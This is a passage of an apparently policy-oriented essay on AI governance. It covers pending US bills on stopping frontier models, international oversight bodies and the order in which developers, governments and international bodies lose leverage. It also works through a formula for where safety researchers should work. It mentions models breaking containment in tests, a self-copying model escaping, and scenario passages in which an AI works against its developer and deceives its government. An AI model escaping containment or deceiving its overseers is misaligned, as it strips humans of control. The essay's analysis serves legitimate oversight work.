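Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law when Keith wrote *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) on 2 December. Two bills introduced on 23 July would give officials clear power to stop a model.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would cover developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Larger developers would have to publish a safety framework and pay for an annual independent audit. The largest, which *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates at roughly five companies, would also face continuous assessment by a licensed outside body.

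The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require a new finding. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. The developer could demand a quick hearing where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Federal officials could not use any other power to restrict a frontier model on these grounds, so the Act might also prevent improvised orders like the June letter to Anthropic.

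By December the bill's future was unclear. Suhas Subramanyam, one of its Democratic sponsors, had pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing AI systems after the Hugging Face breach, as Kelley reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). The original bill would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would let stricter state laws stand. She had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

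The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the ability to slow or shut down their most powerful systems. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. Systems that a company offers to others are covered only if they also earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. The bill was still before the Homeland Security Committee in late November, but Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted it passed before January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

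Lieu's bill might not cover the earlier attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal OpenAI test with an unreleased model. The bill excludes incidents inside structured tests and applies to systems that companies offer to others. Obernolte and Trahan's bill covers internal use. Neither bill would help much once a model's weights had spread, because a company can shut down a model on its own servers but not the copies other people hold.

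Both bills would preserve a government's leverage over companies it can identify, but they would do little to establish the regime Barnett describes, because they neither cap training compute nor gather chips into monitored sites. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, comes closer, since it would pause advanced development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. The annual defence bill may do more to control hardware in the short term. House leaders of both parties support adding chip export restrictions to it, and one proposal would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them, though the ban would not locate chips that smugglers already have.

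Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January lapses, and its sponsors must start again. Once enacted, the FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write its main rules. At the rates Barnett cites, a model that took 10^26 operations to train on the day of signing would take about 1.3 × 10^25 to 5.8 × 10^25 operations to train by the end of that period. A new developer could then train an equally capable model without coming under the Act. Trahan's summary of the original bill describes a power to raise the compute threshold, but none to lower it.

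## Judging what international bodies can do, and for how long

A national law on AI stops at the border, and a dangerous model can come from a country that has no such law. An international body could in principle reach further, but only as long as states choose to fund it, admit its inspectors to laboratories and punish companies that defy it.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, depends on developers, many of them American, for early access to their models. The Trump administration blocked American labs from giving it that access until 11 October 2026, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. During the block, the institute could not examine those models early, however good its staff and tests were. An international inspectorate would be just as vulnerable to such a block.

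Such a body may therefore not be able to work yet, because it can do so only once the main states agree to lend it support. It also cannot remain effective for long after those states lose the will or the means to restrict AI themselves. If governments can no longer find the chips, as Barnett fears, inspectors who rely on governments to locate data centres will not find them either. The body can keep its records and its reputation for accuracy, but it needs others to act on what it reports.

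### What exists in late 2026

The main global bodies and forums on AI only inform, by collecting evidence, hosting discussions or comparing methods. None of them can compel a company or a state to do something by imposing consequences if it refuses.

The UN's forum is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which all 193 member states may attend. Its mandate, as quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, is "to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned" and to encourage open discussion. That wording gives it no power to inspect developers or bind states. Its first session, in Geneva in July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The session produced a summary of what participants discussed and where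 their views were converging.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI supplies the Dialogue with evidence. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and are independent of governments and companies, CADE notes. In its preliminary report, published on 1 July, the Panel said that policymakers need scientific evidence to govern AI well, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). In its later first thematic report, on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), the Panel urged governments to introduce protections without waiting for a full scientific explanation of how incidents happen, according to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI, il panel ONU chiede regole subito ai governi*.

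Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, thinks such panels depend on a fragile balance. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), he argues that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. An institution loses its authority if it fails to keep this balance. Authority is the only power the Panel has, so a call for action that a major government regards as partisan could weaken it considerably.

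The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, also chairs the separate *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which avoids this risk by recommending no policies. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated advisers for the report. The advisers gave only technical feedback and did not endorse any particular policy.

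National AI institutes also compare their testing methods through an international network. Such a network can spread good tests quickly, but it has no more access to models than its members have. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, observes that public agencies mostly rely on what developers report or on voluntary access agreements. It also notes that the £100 million Britain committed over two years when it announced its institute in 2023 is less than the major labs spend in a week.

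The summit series began in the same year at Bletchley Park in England, with a focus on the risks of the most advanced models. Britain hoped to make it permanent. As more governments took an interest in AI, fewer of them were willing to follow the British agenda, and France dropped the focus on safety when it hosted. The UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. There Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a power that the UN does not have. He called on states to agree by the following year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*.

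The European Union is the main exception, because its members have given it the authority to make law, and its AI Act binds companies that sell in Europe. But Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that the Act has much influence elsewhere. They point out that Europe has few frontier developers and that many countries that were once expected to copy its rules have turned away from them.

### Leicht's case that prevention came too late

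Before the incidents of 2026, Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argued in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that most proposals for global AI institutions misread the problem. He thinks the main states do not want what these institutions would give them. Supporters, he says, treat the problem as one of coordination, which a clever enough design could solve to every state's satisfaction.

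Leicht starts with the United States, which controls a major part of the chip supply and is home to the companies that build most frontier models. He writes that an agreement without the United States would be a farce, but that the country needs little from anyone else. If Americans wanted to change how companies develop or deploy AI, they could mostly do it through state or federal law. In earlier decades, a government in that position might have used a treaty to spread its own standards and make it easier for its companies to operate abroad. But Leicht thinks the United States has no standard to spread and prefers bilateral bargains in its foreign policy. It may want factories, military bases or intelligence from other countries, but it does not want them to do more about AI.

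He adds that inspection would be a burden for both great powers, because each would have to let outsiders near confidential model weights and training methods, or at least trust an institution that held such secrets. China might also have to accept scrutiny of smuggled chips. Smaller states cannot push the two into an agreement, because they know less about AI and have few threats to make. If they try, Washington and Beijing may suspect them of wanting to slow the leaders down to catch up.

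These problems get worse with time, because a treaty takes years and governments keep changing their minds about what AI is in the meantime. Leicht gives the example of the EU's AI Act, which began as technical legislation about consumer markets. When AI became a prominent issue, ministers and heads of government took over from the officials who had negotiated the early compromises. The new negotiators cared about economic competition and had little reason to honour compromises made for other purposes, and the Act nearly failed. A treaty that starts with deepfakes and jobs could run into the same problem once governments begin to worry about weapons.

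Leicht also thinks that governments disagree about how much AI matters. He cites the Biden administration's plan to sort countries into three tiers for access to American chips. He argues that India and much of the EU should have fought hard over their places, but they barely reacted. Their muted reaction is fairly weak evidence of ignorance, since they may have lobbied in private or expected the next administration to withdraw the plan, as it did.

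The claim that America needs little from others is strongest for harms that American law can prevent, and much weaker for an AI race. Congress can restrict OpenAI but not a Chinese developer, so an American government that feared the race itself would need Beijing's cooperation. Leicht partly allows for this. He notes that the naval arms race outlasted the First World War by four years and ended with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, when Britain could no longer afford it and the Americans had little need for more ships. He expects AI agreements to come the same way, late and on narrow subjects, after the costs have become obvious. The AI talks that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 are consistent with that forecast.

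### What Washington and Beijing object to

The two governments resist a strong international body for different reasons. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, the United States sees no reason to constrain its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home, and it currently prefers to shield the industry from any regulation. It has also left several international organisations, including the World Health Organization. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September fits this position because it has no formal enforcement mechanism and gives no foreign body a role.

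According to the same account, China cannot accept verification terms that would give third parties access to confidential weights and training processes. But it does not appear to object to international institutions as such, since it continues to build up its own multilateral organisations.

A body that asked only for reports of serious incidents would avoid most of China's objection, because a report need not reveal any model weights. The American objection would still apply if reporting were compulsory. A body with the right to inspect training runs would face both objections.

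### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues largely accept Leicht's diagnosis and argue that a crisis could break the deadlock, such as a financial collapse caused by AI failures or the loss of control over a system. They say a sudden, visible disaster changes how much harm leaders expect from inaction and temporarily weakens the people who could veto a response. The Chernobyl accident led to agreement on nuclear safety norms, and the 2007–08 financial crisis produced the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, and the Basel III rules for banks.

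These openings are short because attention moves on, interest groups regain their strength or another crisis takes over. Governments therefore do best when they can use existing institutions, experts and monitoring systems. The response to the 2017 WannaCry attack, in which malicious software locked computers around the world, went through networks of security specialists and strengthened national cyber authorities. Wilkinson and colleagues treat the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning.

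Preparing inspectors in advance can give them more time to work. Suppose, with invented dates, that the United States would accept inspectors from the start of 2027 to the end of 2030, and China from the start of 2029 to the end of 2032. The two periods overlap only in 2029 and 2030. If recruiting and training the inspectors takes 18 months and begins when China agrees, they can work for six months, compared with two years if they are ready beforehand.

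Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft modular treaties now, agree on red lines and give AI institutes a formal emergency role with defined triggers. They also recommend tools for shutting models down and private channels between rival governments. Leicht also wants proposals prepared in advance. He wants them short enough for exhausted leaders to adopt late at night, and divisible so that leaders can accept one part without the rest. He warns that rushed diplomacy can go badly wrong, as it did at Versailles in 1919, when the wish to punish Germany prevailed over expert advice. He would also put more effort into informing likely mediators such as Switzerland, Qatar and India.

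Wilkinson and colleagues chose three prominent historical cases for their variety, so the cases do not show how often a crisis leads to good rules. A more serious problem with relying on a crisis is that an AI crisis might itself end governments' ability to act, for example if a model that can copy itself escapes. After the banking collapse, the world recovered and then wrote new rules for banks. The strategy works for AI only if a smaller disaster comes first and people draw the right lesson from it.

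The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was a smaller disaster of roughly this kind. By late November it had led to many proposals, but the UN was still asking for a framework. Perhaps the damage was too small to frighten leaders, or perhaps no one had a suitable agreement ready.

### The scientists' proposal

On 13 October, more than 400 scientists from 34 countries published an open letter calling for a new international body. They included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who wrote a standard textbook on AI. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who helped draft the letter, told Nichols that the drafters were concerned about models breaking out of containment during tests (*Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026).

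dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes the signatories' three recommendations. Organisations that build or test models capable of cyberattacks should contain them far more securely, starting by air-gapping them (cutting them off from outside networks). Governments and experts should set up a body to standardise safer ways of giving such models internet access and to "record and track containment failures". Organisations would have to report security incidents involving such failures to this body, which would eventually make them public.

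Most of this is informing. The signatories wrote that organisations "must" report, but the letter has no legal force, and the body could not punish a company for failing to report unless states made that an offence. A registry would still be useful without inspectors, because developers learn about each other's failures mostly from the news. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher who signed the letter, compared the idea to the study of air accidents, from which the whole aviation industry learns. He told Australia's ABC that countries could share reports without adopting the same regulations.

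Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. According to CNA, he thinks the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks from AI. The signatories partly agree, calling some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. LeCun's view is a reason to doubt the larger warnings, but it does little to weaken the case for the registry, because accident reports help other engineers avoid such failures.

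Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had said a few days earlier that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue systems. That may be true of companies' conduct in Europe, but Europe cannot by itself require an American or Chinese lab to report a failed test of a model it has never sold there.

Others want a body with more power. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, has suggested a "technology stability board" that would collect incident reports and regulate testing, evaluation and release. He raised it with his G7 counterparts in September. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes a body that would ensure that states register models and set tripwires, which are thresholds that trigger further precautions. States could enforce its standards by closing their markets to those that did not comply. This would give the body force only as long as the states with the largest markets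 were willing to lose trade over it.

### How to tell that the window is opening

Money is the easiest sign to check. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that the UN supports a network of 27 centres that help countries build up their knowledge of AI, and that Guterres has proposed a fund for such work. Payments into the fund would show that states take the work seriously, but they would help restrain developers only if some of the money paid for testing or inspection. For that purpose, mandatory annual contributions from members are better than a large single donation, because inspectors need to know that they will still have jobs after the next election.

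An international body's staff is a better sign of what it can do than its membership. Forty eminent scientists can assess published evidence, but checking a developer's claims takes full-time engineers with their own computers. If governments begin lending people from their AI institutes to an international team, they are building a body that could work in an emergency.

A right of inspection would mean more than either if no government could suspend it at will. The British institute's experience is a useful standard for judging this. Access that Washington can stop and restore within a few months depends on Washington's goodwill, and a body that relies on it will probably lose it during a dispute, when the information matters most.

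Binding duties on developers need to be in the laws of the countries where they work. An American law that required companies to report containment failures to an international registry, and fined them for hiding failures, would do more than a resolution by 193 countries encouraging them to report. A comparable Chinese law would be just as important.

Declarations and deadlines are much weaker evidence of what international bodies can do. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* reported that 200 experts called in September 2025 for international red lines on AI by the end of 2026. Five weeks before that deadline, Guterres was asking for a framework in 2027. The Global Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027, according to Fudan University (2026). If, at that meeting, the United States and China commit inspectors or accept a duty to report, the window for passing leverage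 to international bodies will have begun to open. If the meeting produces only another summary of areas of agreement, the UN will be left with the powers it has now.

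## Putting the closing dates in order

The usual assumption is that developers will lose their leverage first, then governments, and finally international bodies, because each can restrain more projects than the one before. An actor can hold back a dangerous capability only until someone it cannot restrain develops the same one. A developer can restrain only itself, so it loses its leverage when any competitor catches up. The US government can restrain every American developer, so it keeps its leverage until a foreign one catches up. If the United States and China acted together through an international body, only a third country or a hidden project could end their leverage.

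Suppose an American company is four months ahead of its nearest American rival, nine months ahead of the nearest Chinese rival and 40 months ahead of the nearest hidden project. The company can delay the capability by four months, Washington by nine, and the American and Chinese governments together by 40. A decision-maker with wider reach has fewer outside rivals who could catch up, so its window can't close before the window of one with narrower reach, but the two may close together. If the Chinese rival is only two months behind, the company and Washington have two months each, and handing the decision to Washington gains no time.

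These figures hold only if each actor is ready and willing to act. An international body would have the widest reach, but it would take the longest to build and would depend on states for access, so its window might close before it exists.

### If companies come to outweigh states

Governments could lose their leverage before developers do if companies became too powerful for them to restrain. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) describes several ways this could happen. A company can keep officials from learning how its models work, lobby for international rules that weaken national ones, or threaten to move abroad. As a precedent, the paper cites the British East India Company, which by the 19th century had a private army and collected taxes.

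Singh and Reuel also think that governments and AI companies depend on each other, even as they struggle for power. Governments subsidise the companies, which supply them with surveillance systems and weapons. Governments also control things developers need, including chips and, in many places, the electricity grid. Singh and Reuel quote another scholar, Coroado, who does not expect technology companies to replace states but warns that they may "capture, subdue or, at times, ignore political power".

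*Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, a 2025 essay, argues that existing American laws on militarily useful technology would let the government take control of a developer once officials took artificial general intelligence (AGI) seriously. It adds that AI would have to improve very quickly to escape a motivated government with jurisdiction over the developer's staff and leaders. Its author claims no legal expertise and used chatbots to help list the relevant laws. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order is better evidence, because Anthropic immediately switched off two models even though the order's legal basis was doubtful.

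A company is therefore more likely to outlast a government by winning it over than by defying it. Officials who think the national interest depends on one company's success will keep their legal powers but may never use them, in which case the company would make the decisions that matter.

### If every window shrinks at once

Automated AI research could leave all three actors with too little time, and the Brussels think tank CFG warns that it could outpace human oversight. *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes an extreme case in which the leading company is making a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week by September 2027.

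Suppose that at today's pace of research a company would lose its leverage in four months and its government in 36. If research ran 50 times faster, the company would lose its leverage in about two and a half days and the government in about three weeks. The company would still lose first, but nobody could complete a handover in between. A much smaller speedup could also prevent one. The gap at today's pace is 32 months, so a 12-month handover fits only if research runs less than about 2.7 times as fast as it does now.

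This calculation assumes everything that ends an actor's leverage speeds up equally. Factories and data centres would still take time to build, so a government that restrains AI by tracking chips might lose its leverage more slowly than one that relies on limits to research. Computing power also limits research. The company in *AI 2027* runs 300,000 copies of its model at about 50 times human thinking speed, but its progress is only about 50 times faster because the experiments need so many chips.

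### If international bodies never gain leverage

The last window, for a deal between the United States and China, may never open. In 2026 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, proposed Plan A, a deal between the two countries to slow AI development. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the main obstacle to such a deal is relative power. The two governments would have to agree on who keeps the lead, who inspects military sites and who gains from a slowdown. Plan A would attract China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, but Friedman thinks Washington would reject those terms. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment.

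*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes the full text of an example treaty and acknowledges that the United States would give up its lead in AI, risk leaking sensitive information through inspections and impose costs on industry and financial markets. It recommends the treaty anyway because it considers a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, more dangerous.

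### The assumption that decides between them

The order depends most on the speed of automated research. If AI improves steadily, officials will have time to notice what a company can do and to use the powers they already have, so governments will probably keep their leverage longer than developers do. If research becomes several times faster before governments have prepared, all the actors will lose their leverage at nearly the same time.

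Whether international bodies join the sequence depends on both the speed of AI progress and whether Washington and Beijing come to fear the technology more than they fear each other. Slower progress gives them more chances to reach that point, but they could still go twenty years without agreeing on anything.

### Who decides in *AI 2027*

In the scenario, the American company OpenBrain leads the AI race, and the Chinese company DeepCent follows. Until the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain's executives make the important decisions. In July its American competitors ask for rules to slow it down, but OpenBrain already has the president's support. In September its safety team finds signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company. The executives hesitate to stop using the model because DeepCent is only two months behind.

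In October somebody leaks the safety team's memo, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. The committee faces the same choice, with the same two-month lead. The government can restrain OpenBrain's American competitors, but the nearest rival is Chinese, so moving the decision to a government body gains no time.

The story then splits into different endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. China's leader offers large concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause development, but the president refuses because America is winning. People eventually lose control to the AIs.

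In the other ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. The president uses the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry, to close five American competitors' AGI projects. OpenBrain buys most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's AI computing from 20% to 50%. Power over the AI systems passes to an enlarged committee with five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president.

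In December 2027 the American and Chinese governments consider a pause, a joint project and an international regulator, but choose none. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028. The two countries reach a deal in July, but their AI systems negotiate it, and the Chinese system deceives its own government about the terms. The international agreement comes last, in keeping with the usual order, when the people approving it have very little leverage left.

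The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) puts two of OpenBrain's American competitors one month behind it, instead of about six months as in the original. A company with a one-month lead could not pause for long before another American company overtook it, so passing the decision to Washington would gain more time than it did in the original.

Governments act much earlier in Plan A, the scenario set out in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. Superintelligence would arrive in 2030, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Larsen, one of the planners, who wants development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". The group calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction". One reader objected that it leaves out a likely event, a US government takeover of the companies,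 and doubted that a deal with China was compatible with private ownership of such systems.

Kokotajlo helped write both scenarios, but international agreement comes too late in one and in time in the other, largely because the scenarios have different purposes. Scenarios like these reflect their writers' assumptions and cannot show how the world will behave. They are still a good way to check whether a plan is coherent, which Kokotajlo and his colleagues call "scenario scrutiny", according to Lawfare.

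### What players do in simulation games

In a game, the players make the choices, although the designers still decide who takes part and what can happen. The longest published record comes from Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game in which players act for AI companies and for the American and Chinese governments. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of people who had run 43 games over four years. Players often reached international agreements, but these were hard to keep robust, and unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of a game.

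The design affects what such a game can show. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes an early version with eight players, four of whom ran Alphabet and Tencent, so it could not test whether companies will matter. The designers also fixed in advance which technologies players could develop.

The research organisation RAND runs two-hour exercises that put governments in charge instead. Players usually act as members of the committee of senior officials that advises the US president on national security. In the Robot Insurgency exercise, a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and a week later the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents caused it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs with 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former officials and the rest analysts.

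The players wanted to shut down infected systems but thought the government was poorly equipped to do it. They also wanted to analyse the AI agents quickly, but noted that most people with the necessary skills work for private companies. The government had the deciding power by design, but its representatives thought they might need the AI labs' help to use it. Until the players knew who was responsible, they disagreed about whether to make military preparations in case China had attacked, or to cooperate rapidly with Beijing in case the cause was a rogue AI.

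Time was the main issue in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise. Players first heard that China was spending $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months. An American company then claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support. Over six runs, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found in *Infinite Potential* that players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who believed the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted to bypass the government's normal procedures. Players who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with China.

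RAND says it has run hundreds of these simulations, and the two reports cover ten runs. The reports are useful evidence of what officials and analysts feel they lack in a crisis, but poor evidence of which actor will lose leverage first, because RAND chose both the crisis and the participants.

### Comparing lead times with forecasts

Several new laws have fixed starting dates. New York's RAISE Act, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois will require audits from 2028. The European Union has postponed its rules for high-risk AI. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI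 Enters Into Force* (2026).

Verification has no official starting date. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary of the plan, estimates that it would take one to two years to develop verification that works without trust between the two countries. The estimate comes from people who want governments to build the tools. Governments would also need time to agree on the tools and install them.

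The forecasts concern different events. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026), but that target may slip. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 for AI that can do all of the coding at an AI company. Anthropic expects "transformative AI systems" by 2028. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reported a much later expert median of 2050 for AGI. Its definition is demanding, since the system must outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

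The table shows whether each capacity would be available before each of these dates.

| Capacity | Available from | March 2028 (OpenAI) | Mid-2028 (AI Futures) | Mid-2030 (AI Futures) | 2050 (expert panel) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York safety plans and incident reports | January 2027 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU duties for high-risk uses | December 2027 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Illinois audits | 2028 | Uncertain | Uncertain | Yes | Yes |
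| EU duties for regulated products | August 2028 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Verification tools, if work starts in January 2027 | January 2028 to January 2029 | Only if ready within 14 months | Only if ready within 18 months | Yes | Yes |

If the early forecasts are right, governments will have more information about developers in time, but little new power to stop them. New York will receive incident reports more than a year before OpenAI's target date. The EU's duties for high-risk uses will also take effect before that date, but they cover how organisations use AI in areas such as hiring, so they would do little to restrain a company automating its own research. None of the measures in the table gives an official a clear power to halt a training run.

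Verification is the capacity whose arrival depends most on a decision governments can still make. If the tools take two years to develop, work would have had to start by March 2026 for them to be ready by OpenAI's target date, but could start as late as mid-2028 for the mid-2030 forecast. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures for the risks of automated research. That would save time later, even if neither government is willing to accept a treaty now.

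A "yes" in the table doesn't mean the capacity will work, since a law can take effect before the state has hired anyone able to check a developer's reports. The forecast dates aren't points of no return either. Governments might keep their leverage for years after AI can do all of a company's coding, or lose it earlier because a dangerous model's weights leak.

### If the sceptics are right

The experts' median applies only if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. The panel's median estimate of the chance of that was 80%. On the same condition, superforecasters, who have unusually good prediction records, gave a median of 2047. If these dates are right, every capacity in the table will be available about twenty years early, and governments will have time to test and repair institutions.

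Kokotajlo's group has moved towards later dates. *AI 2027* puts automated coding in January 2027 and superintelligence by April 2028 at the latest, whereas *AI 2040* puts superintelligence in 2030 if governments do nothing. But the Forecasting Research Institute wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A median of 2050 means that an earlier date is as likely as a later one, so it doesn't rule out the 2030s.

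Under the slow view, acting hastily can also do harm. Rules written for today's models may not suit the dangerous ones that come later, and a compute limit becomes less useful as algorithms improve. A government that rushes to take control of AI companies could concentrate power in a few hands and start a more hostile race, according to the essay on government control. The players in Two Moonshots who wanted to bypass normal procedures would have given up those safeguards for nothing if AGI had been decades away.

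Acting too early does much more harm with some measures than with others. If governments develop verification tools in 2027 and don't need them until 2045, they will have wasted some money and will have to update the tools for new chips. If they ban frontier training in 2027 and the ban isn't needed until 2045, they may delay useful medicines and products for many years. A legislature that is told 2028 is its last chance to act, and then sees 2028 pass without a disaster, will probably also be harder to persuade the next time.

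## Deciding whether to move safety work to another actor

If developers lose their leverage over AI before governments do, it seems to follow that people and money should move too, going at each step to the actor with the most time left to use its leverage. Safety researchers would leave developers to work with governments, and some would later move on to international bodies.

However, an actor that can still influence AI may not do so, or may act too late. A government might be able to restrain AI for another ten years but ignore its advisers throughout. Or it might take their advice but lose its ability to restrain AI before it can pass a law and hire inspectors. A developer with only 18 months of leverage left may be able to adopt a new safeguard in three months. Choosing between them requires estimating how likely each is to act, how much good that would do and how soon.

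### A rule for comparing actors

A simple rule combines those estimates with the length of the window:

value = (chance the actor acts × effect if it does) × exp(−d/w)

The final term, exp(−d/w), is the probability that the window is still open when the work takes effect. Here d is the delay before the work takes effect, and w is the average time left before the window closes. The probability is about 90% if d is a tenth of w, and about 37% if the two are equal.

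The formula assumes that the window, while still open, is equally likely to close in any month. That assumption suits a developer's lead, which a rival could end at any time with a surprise release, but not a window with a known closing date, such as 3 January for the bills in the present Congress. Advice on those bills keeps its value while Congress has time to pass them, then loses all of it at once.

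In an example with invented numbers, a safety researcher at an AI developer is considering moving to a government. The developer has a 60% chance of acting on her work, and doing so would remove half of a certain risk. The government has only a 30% chance of acting on it, but doing so would remove all of the risk. The expected reduction in risk is 30% in both cases.

| Option | Chance × effect | Delay (d) | Average window (w) | Value |
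|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay with the developer | 0.3 | 0.25 years | 1.5 years | 0.254 |
| Move to the government | 0.3 | 1.5 years | 4 years | 0.206 |

She should stay. The government's window is more than twice as long, but her work there would take six times as long to have an effect.

Moving becomes the better choice if the developer's average window falls below about 0.67 years (eight months), or if the government's chance of acting rises from 30% to 37%. Nobody can estimate that chance to within seven percentage points, so the rule can't settle a close case. She can still use it to identify which estimate her decision depends on, and therefore what she should find out before she resigns.

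### Work that serves both actors

The researcher could also stay where she is and prepare the government to act, for example by adapting the developer's testing tools for officials. This handover depends on both windows. The developer's must still be open after 0.25 years, when she passes on the tools, and the government's after one year, when officials can use them. If the windows close independently of each other, the value is

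0.3 × h × exp(−0.25/1.5) × exp(−1/4) = 0.198h

The efficiency factor h is the ratio of what an hour of her work achieves through the handover to what it would achieve directly. If h is 1, the handover is slightly worse than moving and clearly worse than staying. The handover is better than staying when h exceeds 1.28. h could easily be higher than that for tools that save a government team a year of development, but it would be far lower for a report that no official has time to read.

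### If the windows close together

Automated AI research could shorten both windows at once. If both have an average of 1.5 years left and close at the same moment, staying is still worth 0.254, but moving is worth only 0.110. The handover is worth 0.154h, so h has to exceed 1.65 for the handover to beat staying. If the shared average is six months, the government's chance of acting multiplied by its effect has to be about 12 times the same product for the developer before moving makes sense.

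If AI research is about to accelerate, everyone has less time, which favours whichever work has an effect soonest. In this example that is work at the developer, so the expected acceleration is a poor reason to move.

But a shared cause isn't harmful in itself. If the averages remain 1.5 and four years, but whatever closes the government's window also closes the developer's, the value of the handover rises slightly, to 0.211h, because fewer separate events can stop it.

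### The cost of moving

A researcher who leaves a laboratory for government has to be recruited and learn the new job. If this adds six months to the delay, the value of moving falls from 0.206 to 0.182, and moving is better only if the developer's average window is below six months, instead of eight. The researcher also loses access to unreleased models and the trust of her colleagues, and she may be unable to return if she was wrong.

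A graduate choosing a first job has no access inside a laboratory to lose, and a donor with uncommitted money can redirect it fairly quickly. Newcomers and new money should therefore usually move before established staff do. An employee who has decided to go will probably lose the least by continuing to do useful work at the laboratory until a government makes an offer with a start date.

### Arguments for moving

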